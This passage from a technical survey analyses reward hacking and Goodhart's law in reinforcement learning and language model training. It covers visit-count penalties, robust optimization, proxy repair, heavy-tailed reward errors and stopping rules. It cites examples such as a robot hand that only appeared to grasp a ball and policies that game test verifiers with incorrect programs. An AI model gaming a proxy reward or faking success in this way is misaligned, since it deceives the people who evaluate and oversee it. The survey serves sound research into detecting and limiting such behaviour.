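The reference policy has no proxy gain and no penalty, so its bound is zero. A policy that maximizes this objective therefore has a bound of at least zero and cannot be worse than the reference policy. In the three-action problem, $\lambda$ is 0.37, and the maximizing policy never refuses, writes carefully 47% of the time and pads 53% of the time. Its true return is 0.57, which is better than 0.4 but far from 1.

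In general, the theorem guarantees no more than avoiding a loss. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one environment in which some policy improves both returns but the bound is not positive for any policy, and another in which maximizing the bound gives a truly optimal policy. Which of these environments a real task resembles is an empirical question.

### Why the penalty is on visit counts

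Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities, the usual kind in language model training, cannot replace the penalty in Theorem 5.1. For any such penalty built from a standard family of divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true return.

In this construction, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return. The proxy reward ranks the bad state above the good one. The proxy and true rewards agree on two further states, which keeps their correlation positive. In an example with a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 in that state and about 0.0003 averaged over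 the whole run, but the new policy spends a third more time in the bad state. This raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount. The penalty in Theorem 5.1 is 0.145, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the new policy scores lower than the reference policy under the objective based on visit counts.

The same thing happens in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent chooses insulin doses. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but it eventually takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

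For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the divergence between visit counts equals the average divergence between response distributions, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. In this setting, the proposal amounts to replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties based on visit counts and on response distributions to differ again when models act over many turns or use tools.

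### Four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator and language model training. In the glucose simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. For the language model, a reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold reward, a fixed stand-in for the true reward, and a much smaller reward model served as the proxy. The reference policies imitate a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator, a standard insulin controller in the glucose simulator, and a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies in the pandemic simulator. For the language model, the reference policy is the model before reinforcement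 learning.

In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing it without a penalty led to a much lower true return. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, with the best penalty strength found for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
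|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Penalizing visit counts made the clearest difference in the glucose simulator, where it closed most of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. It closed little of the corresponding gap in the pandemic simulator. For the language model, the two penalties gave similar medians, but the KL penalty was less reliable. A separate language model judged the responses against those of the reference policy. The five runs with the chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons, while the runs with the KL penalty won 12% to 54%.

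These results support the penalty more than the guarantee. The strengths in the table are the ones that gave the highest true return, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward could not find them. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ avoids this problem and is always at least as strict as the theorem requires, so it should prevent a loss relative to the reference policy. This setting gave a true return of −1.85 in the traffic simulator, better than the reference policy, but −113.3 in the glucose simulator, much worse than the reference policy's −72.6. The theorem assumes exact visit counts and an exact maximizer, and training provides neither. The algorithm, ORPO, estimates the ratio of visit counts with a second neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

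### Training against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask which policy does best if the true reward is the worst one that fits the known facts. They consider all rewards with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and choose the policy whose lowest return over this set is highest. If $g$ is the gain in proxy return in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true return, also in standard deviations, is

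$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_0})-g^2}.$$

This bound is the exact minimum over the set, so no valid bound that uses the same information can be higher. For the policy that always pads, it gives a loss of 0.2, which equals the actual loss, while Theorem 5.1 allows a loss of 0.25. For the even mixture of careful and padded summaries, the actual gain is 0.2, of which this bound guarantees 0.155 and Theorem 5.1 guarantees 0.096.

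The three-action problem also shows that methods of this kind cannot distinguish the true reward from another with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. Under the uniform reference policy, exactly two rewards have a mean of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.58 with the proxy. One is the true reward. The other gives 0.09 for refusing, 0.10 for a careful summary and 1.01 for a padded one, so always padding would be optimal if it were the true reward. The max-min policy therefore chooses the careful summary 47% of the time and the padded one otherwise, which gives a return of 0.58 under either reward.

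In experiments on the same environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive true returns. The first result is expected, since their method optimizes worst-case return. Their more informative finding is that policies trained with ORPO still reached states that the reference policy never visits, where Theorem 5.1 does not apply. They trace this to undertraining of the network that estimates the visit-count ratio, and training it for longer greatly reduced the problem. They also had to choose the correlation $r$ by trying several values, because it cannot be measured directly without the true reward. The values they chose ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

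### Repairing the proxy

A single comparison between a careful and a padded summary would distinguish the two rewards in the three-action problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect such comparisons and use them to correct the proxy. Their method trains a policy on the current proxy, has a person compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy, learns a correction to add to the original proxy, and repeats. The correction is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the original proxy matches the person's preference. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward of the behaviour the person disliked over raising the reward of the other. In the three-action problem, this would mean cutting the reward for padding to below 0.9.

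Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least that of the reference policy, so the repaired reward passes the threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues set. The proof makes strong assumptions about the person, who must make no mistakes, compare every run of one policy with every run of the other, and judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. The repaired reward must also agree with all of the person's comparisons.

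The experiments used answers simulated from the true reward, with some noise. On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and small gridworld tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. It worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network. The theorem doesn't explain this, because doing at least as well as a random policy is a very weak guarantee. The comparisons seem to help mainly by showing what the proxy gets wrong. But in the glucose simulator, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

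### Objections to the reference policy

Whether a proxy is hackable under this definition depends on the reference policy. Suppose both rewards in the three-action problem stay fixed, so that the optimal policy for the proxy always pads and has a true return of 0.2. If the reference policy refuses nine requests in ten and splits the rest evenly between careful and padded summaries, its true return is 0.06 and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.79. Always padding is then an improvement, and the proxy is not hackable. If the reference policy never refuses and splits its summaries evenly, the correlation is −1, because the two rewards order the only two actions it takes in opposite ways. The proxy reward then doesn't qualify as a proxy, so the definition does not apply, even though optimizing that reward cuts the true return from 0.6 to 0.2.

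Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy is a free parameter, so falling below it need not be harmful if it was a good policy to begin with. They add that a single threshold provides no scale, since a policy that falls just short of it and one that falls far short are both simply hacking. Their own definition uses two values. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected true return of a course of events that is unrelated to what the designer wants, which they formalize as the simplest probability distribution over sequences of states, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

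$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline value, so it counts as catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$. At $\eta=1$, the agent has done as badly as if everything people had built up were gone. In one example, people have already moved the state of a 48-by-48 grid close to a spot they like and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting point and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit.

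Their other main example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. The simplest distributions produce random blocks or empty air, so the orthogonal value corresponds to losing the city. Losing the city is still far better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value over the worst case because they are concerned with agents that are indifferent to what people want rather than malicious.

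The definition replaces the choice of a reference policy with other choices, including the programming language, which determines what counts as simplest. One could design a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though the paper dismisses such languages as pathological. The definition also makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Unlike the definition based on correlation, it does not yet come with a bound or a training objective, so it can be used to grade an outcome but not to determine how hard a designer can safely optimize a given proxy.

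## Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and why the tails of the error matter

How far a designer can optimize a proxy before it stops helping depends on why the proxy diverges from the true reward. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and therefore keeps only the states of the world where a metric exceeds a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the four categories to reward models, which usually learn to score answers from human comparisons of answers.

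In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that raises it. People who compare answers sometimes prefer the worse one, and a reward model trained on their choices learns some of these mistakes. An answer with a top score is probably good, but a mistake has probably also raised its score.

In the *extremal* variant, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model may then give its highest scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the fitted relationship was only ever an approximation from cases where the world works differently outside the observed range.

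In the *causal* variant, the proxy depends on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality, but adding words to an answer does not make it more informative. This variant requires an intervention, such as training a policy to write longer answers, which breaks the link between length and informativeness. Picking the longest of several existing answers does not change that link.

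In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. One subtype is named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. They thought the language models in their experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

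Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant, and it is hard to classify. One could test it by lengthening answers within the ordinary range. If the extra words make a 300-word answer better than a 100-word one, and quality drops only past 1,000 words, the failure is extremal. If extra words never helped, the failure is causal, and the proxy is already wrong about ordinary answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy can have a large error close to where optimization starts. Comparisons between very long answers would correct the extremal failure, while the causal one calls for pairs of answers that differ only in length. Both failures can occur in the same reward model, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

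### How much of a high score is real

The regressional variant has an exact formula. Let $V$ be the true reward of an answer and $U=V+X$ its proxy score, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$. Measure both from their averages and suppose that both are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $V=v$ given a score of $u$ is proportional to

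$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\Big).$$

The first factor is how common answers of true reward $v$ are, and the second is how probable the required error is. Completing the square in $v$ gives a normal density whose centre is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

The expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the score. When the true reward and the error have equal variances, that fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5, and each additional point of score adds half a point of expected true reward.

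The formula can be applied to *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If both variances are 1, the answer kept from 10 has an average proxy score of 2.2 and an average true reward of 1.1. With 100 answers, these averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8. Selecting on the true reward would give average true rewards of 1.5 and 2.5. Under these assumptions, noise reduces the gain, but more selection always increases the true reward. Gao and colleagues use this result to diagnose their experiments, in which the gold reward eventually fell as the proxy rose. Either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

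*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional variant seems the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". This correction gives the expected true reward for each score, but it changes which answer ranks first only when some scores are noisier than others. Otherwise it shrinks every score by the same fraction. Suppose the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1, while an answer that scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 1.2, so the second is the better choice. The designer needs the error variances to make this correction, and needs some observations of the true reward to estimate them.

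The factor of one-half does not depend on normality. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and have the same distribution, they are interchangeable, so each contributes half of their sum on average. When their distributions differ, the result at high scores depends on which one produces extreme values more often.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$, for large $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $\bar F(x)\,e^{kx}$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $k>0$. Otherwise the distribution is *light-tailed*. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. If $\bar F(x)=e^{-x}$, values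 above 10 occur about once in 22,000 draws and values above 20 about once in 485 million. If $\bar F(x)=x^{-3}$, they occur once in 1,000 draws and once in 8,000.

Suppose a designer keeps only answers that score above a threshold $t$. An answer with true reward $v$ passes if its error exceeds $t-v$. If errors are independent of true reward, selection therefore multiplies the share of answers with reward $v$ by a factor proportional to $\bar F_X(t-v)$, the probability that the error exceeds $t-v$. The effect of selection depends on how much more likely a slightly better answer is to pass. The following table gives the share of good answers among those that pass when half of all answers are good ($v=1$) and half are bad ($v=0$).

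| Error | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 87% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential, $e^{-x}$ | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$ | 89% | 77% | 66% | 58% | 51% |

With normal errors, the advantage of a good answer grows without limit as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, a good answer is always $e$ times as likely to pass as a bad one, so raising the threshold doesn't help. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears, because an error above 100 is almost as likely as one above 99. At the mildest threshold, power-law errors give the best result of the three, so good results under weak selection are poor evidence of what happens under strong selection.

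Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the two extreme rows. The average true reward of the answers that pass converges to the average over all answers if the error is independent of the true reward and has a tail that is heavy, in a slightly stronger sense than above, and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. The average true reward of the answers that pass grows without limit if $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to 0 and the true reward has no upper limit.

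### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty common in language model training can fail if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In this failure, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*, the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while the true reward stays no better than the reference policy's.

The construction chooses a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. It raises the total probability of all answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$, keeps their relative probabilities, and scales down all other answers to compensate. The rare answers score at least $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

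$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. This holds for any choice of $c$, so the gain can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose the probability that a proxy score exceeds $x$ under the reference policy is $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, which gives an average score of 1.5, and take $c=10$. With $t=1{,}000$, the new policy gives answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred instead of one time in a billion. This raises the average score to 16.5 at a KL divergence of 0.15. With $t$ equal to a million, the average is still 16.5 but the divergence is only 0.0003. The second policy answers as the reference policy does 99.999% of the time, so its true reward can hardly improve unless the rare answers are extremely good. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, the same construction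 would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

The result applies to language models because they build an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole answers therefore corresponds to some policy, whose next-token probabilities come from the reweighted distribution. The proof shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues concede that the policy found by training depends on the training dynamics, and that with a fixed penalty the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow large together.

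The outlook is much better if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If the error is independent of true reward, the error factor has the same average at every level of true reward. The policy therefore favours high true reward as it would with a perfect proxy, and its average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, provided true reward is unbounded. If both are normal with variance 1, $\beta=0.5$ raises the average true reward and the average error by 2 each, so half of the proxy gain is a gain in true reward, as in the regressional formula. This takes a KL divergence of 4, whereas a perfect proxy would need only 2 for the same true gain. The argument requires $e^{U/\beta}$ to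 have a finite average, so the tails must be lighter than exponential for it to work at every $\beta$.

Other penalties handle heavy tails better. In the power-law example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL divergence but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. This family includes KL as a limiting case, and its order-2 member equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 caps the proxy gain if the tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws. They also find that best-of-n sampling avoids the runaway proxy reward, which makes sense because it can multiply the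 probability of an answer by at most $n$. These results limit the proxy gain but do not guarantee any true gain. If the error is much heavier-tailed than the true reward, the answers that best-of-n sampling picks at very large $n$ are no better than average.

### Weak, strong and benign regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top-scoring candidates. Goodhart's law is *weak* if this correlation approaches zero, so further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so further optimization is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also consider the value of the goal, and define "weak" and "strong" differently. They call the law *benign* if the correlation approaches zero but the goal still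 approaches its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal approaches its minimum.

| True reward | Independent error | Average true reward under ever stricter selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, correlation approaches 1 | None | None |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, correlation approaches 0 | Weak | Benign |
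| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the starting average | Strong | Weak |

In the third row, an exponential error with an average of 0.1 makes the true reward level off at 0.90. The fourth row has a negative correlation because, among candidates that pass a high threshold, those with a lower true reward needed larger errors. When a power-law error exceeds a large value, the average excess is proportional to that value. The worse candidates therefore pass the threshold by more, on average, and get higher scores.

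For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest not selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal before selection. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting roughly the top half and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%, while selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal. When both the goal and the error followed power laws, with the error's tail the heavier, the rule would have put the limit near one in 256, but selection became harmful only at about the top four-millionth. If the error is normal, the proxy and the goal stay clearly positively correlated among the selected candidates down to a fraction of roughly $e^{-1/(2(\rho^{-2}-1))}$, which is about one in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. The correlation alone is therefore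 a poor guide to how far selection can safely go.

### When the error depends on the true reward

All the results in the table assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption for a normal goal and a normal error with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Given a proxy score above a high threshold $m$, the expected goal is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

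With $c=0$, this is the regressional fraction. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error ($a>b$), which makes the fraction positive, and conclude that the outcome stays benign when the goal and the error are dependent. A weaker condition is enough. The numerator $a+c$ is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so if everything is normally distributed, optimizing any proxy that correlates positively with the goal under the reference policy raises the goal without limit. Laidlaw and colleagues require the same correlation, but such proxies failed badly in their experiments, so their rewards cannot have followed this pattern.

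Under other forms of dependence between the error and the true reward, light tails do not guarantee that optimizing the proxy keeps raising the true reward. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues consider a normal true reward with variance 1 and an error that is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a very high proxy score almost always comes from an answer in that range with a large positive error, because answers with a true reward that high are far rarer. They say the average true reward tends to 0 as the proxy score increases. The correct limit is 1, because selection still favours the best answers within the range, but with either limit the average true reward stops growing.

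El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal of the selected candidates falls without limit. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is never negative and falls towards zero. With a minimum error of 1 and a power-law error density proportional to $x^{-b}$, the expected goal above a threshold $m$ is about $m^{-(b-1)}$. At a threshold of 10, this is 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.001 for $b=4$, so the lighter tail gives the worse result. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tail, because a larger $b$ also lowers the goal that accompanies an error of a given size.

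The guarantee for KL penalties also fails if $X$ depends on the true reward, because the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ may then differ between levels of true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes this average as an additional factor in the optimal policy. Suppose half of all answers are acceptable and always score 1, while unacceptable answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The reward looks predictive, since acceptable answers average 1 and unacceptable ones 0.05. Yet the optimal policy gives acceptable answers 60% of the time at $\beta=2$, 52% at $\beta=1$ and only 3% at $\beta=0.5$. This happens without heavy tails, since no score exceeds 5.

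In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a plausible mistake makes the measure's error depend on the true goal. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what the user has already seen, and the measure used to evaluate the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the settings was 56,539.

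### Which assumptions real reward models meet

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores for generated text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences with a high reward. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Keeping only the top-scoring answer in about 630,000 would produce the same divergence.

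These are small models from 2023, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails in training, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Training on these scores with a KL penalty was unstable, and a higher proxy reward did not reliably mean a higher gold reward. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the relationship between the two rewards steadier.

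A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, and neither can any reward on a finite set of texts, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If scores span a range of $B$, Pinsker's inequality limits the proxy gain to $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With a range of 1, the KL divergence of 0.0003 from the power-law example would allow a gain of at most 0.012. But a power law cut off at ten million would still allow nearly the whole gain of 15, so the size of the range matters more than the existence of a bound. Squashing an unbounded score into the interval from 0 to 1 with a strictly increasing function rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But it preserves the ranking, so best-of-n sampling would still pick the same answers, including those that rank highest because of a huge error. Clipping the scores can also remove something the designer wanted. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which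 would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards were clipped.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is largely right, because we can observe a reward model's scores but not how they divide into true reward and error. It does not follow that the strong regime, which is the worst one, is the default. The theorems cover particular distributions in the limit of ever stricter selection, and not knowing the tail is equally compatible with a benign outcome. A designer who cannot tell which regime applies still has reason to limit optimization, as Maier and colleagues recommend.

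Real reward models most clearly violate the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, so they think this dependence is the most likely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. They leave open the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

For some proxy rewards, the error cannot be independent of the true reward unless the proxy is perfect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists programmatic verifiers, along with human annotations and AI labels, as sources of proxy rewards. Suppose a verifier gives a program 1 if it passes some tests and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is 1 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. The error is then 0 or −1 for a correct program and 0 or 1 for an incorrect one, so it is independent of the true reward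 only if the verifier never makes a mistake.

A penalty on KL divergence can still help in this case. Suppose the reference policy writes correct programs 30% of the time, and the verifier passes all of them along with 5% of the incorrect ones. Of the policies that always pass, the one closest to the reference has a KL divergence of 1.1 and writes correct programs 90% of the time. A policy that writes only incorrect programs that pass earns the same perfect proxy reward, but its KL divergence is at least 3.4.

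## Why pushing a proxy eventually lowers true reward: the geometry

Optimizing a proxy can lower true reward even when the proxy has no noise, often after a stretch in which both returns rise. Karwowski and colleagues trace this pattern to the shape of the polytope of visit counts. An agent whose visit counts start in the interior can move in whatever direction raises the proxy return fastest, and that direction usually raises the true return too. When the visit counts reach a boundary of the polytope, the agent has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return.

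### The angle between two rewards

A policy's return is the inner product of the reward vector and the visit counts, so only the part of the reward vector parallel to the polytope affects how policies rank. Let $M$ be the orthogonal projection that keeps this part and removes the rest, which is potential shaping. The *projected angle* between a true reward $R_0$ and a proxy $R_1$ is the angle between $MR_0$ and $MR_1$. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards are equivalent, and 180 degrees when they rank all policies in opposite orders. In the two-room environment, the equivalent rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 0, 0) are 37 degrees apart as plain vectors, but their projected angle is 0.

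The projected angle is closely related to the STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues, who prove that these distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret of optimizing one reward in place of another.

In a one-step problem, projecting a reward just means subtracting its average over the actions. For refusing, writing a careful summary and padding, the true reward becomes (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2) and the proxy becomes (−0.63, 0.27, 0.37). The cosine of the angle between them is

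$$\frac{0.34}{0.748\times0.779}=0.58,$$

which gives an angle of about 54 degrees. This cosine equals the correlation between the two rewards under the uniform reference policy. In larger problems the two numbers usually differ, because the correlation weights each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it, while the angle weights all pairs equally.

### Steepest ascent and the turn at the wall

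Karwowski and colleagues model training as *steepest ascent*, a method for linear programs that Denel, Fiorot and Huard (1981) described in *The steepest-ascent method for the linear programming problem*. At each point, the visit counts move in the permitted direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. In the interior, that direction is $MR_1$. At a wall, where some visit count has reached zero, it is the projection of $MR_1$ onto the wall. The path consists of straight segments and ends at a policy with the highest proxy return.

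From the centre of the triangle, where the assistant takes each action a third of the time, the path has two segments.

| Point on the path | Refuse | Careful | Padded | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Edge between B and C | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Corner C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

On the way to the edge, the assistant refuses less and writes more summaries of both kinds, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. At the edge it never refuses, so it can raise the proxy return further only by replacing careful summaries with padded ones, which lowers the true return.

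Whether the true return falls after a turn depends on the angle of the wall relative to the two rewards. The direction perpendicular to the edge between B and C is 5 degrees from the proxy, while the true reward is 54 degrees from the proxy on the careful side. If the true reward had been within 5 degrees of the proxy, or had tilted towards padding instead, the true return would have kept rising along the edge. A turn therefore creates a risk of a drop that grows with the angle between the two rewards.

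The risk also grows with each turn, because the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later segment were steeper than the one before it, the straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier segment. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it instead.

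The gain per unit of distance is $\|MR_1\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction of movement and the projected proxy. As the gain falls, $\alpha$ grows, so the path veers further from the proxy's direction and there is more room for the true reward to point against the path. In the three-action problem, the gain falls from 0.78 on the first segment to 0.07 on the second, as $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 85 degrees. The angle limits what could go wrong on each segment, but the true return may still rise on every segment, or fall on one and recover on the next.

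### When to stop

A designer who cannot see the true reward may still know roughly how far it is from the proxy. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues turns this knowledge into a test. For any two policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, some reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy ranks $\pi_A$ strictly above $\pi_B$ if and only if

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_B)-J_{R_1}(\pi_A)}{\|F^{\pi_B}-F^{\pi_A}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|MR_1\|.$$

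The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance for a step from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_B$, so the inequality means that $\cos\alpha<\sin\theta$, or $\alpha+\theta>90°$. A reward tilted a further $\theta$ away from the step then makes an obtuse angle with the step, so the step lowers its return. If $\alpha+\theta$ is at most 90°, no reward within $\theta$ of the proxy can make an obtuse angle with the step. The paper states the theorem for angles $\theta$ up to 180°, but the theorem fails above 90°, where $\sin\theta$ starts to shrink while the set of possible true rewards keeps growing.

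Under the stopping rule in Corollary 1, training halts before the first step that satisfies the inequality. In the three-action problem, with the correct angle of 54 degrees, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.81 × 0.78 = 0.63. The first segment gains 0.78 per unit of distance, so training continues. The second gains 0.07, so training stops at the edge, where the true return peaks at 0.58. The pseudocode in both the preprint and the conference version reverses the inequality. It continues only while the gain is below the threshold, so it would never leave the centre.

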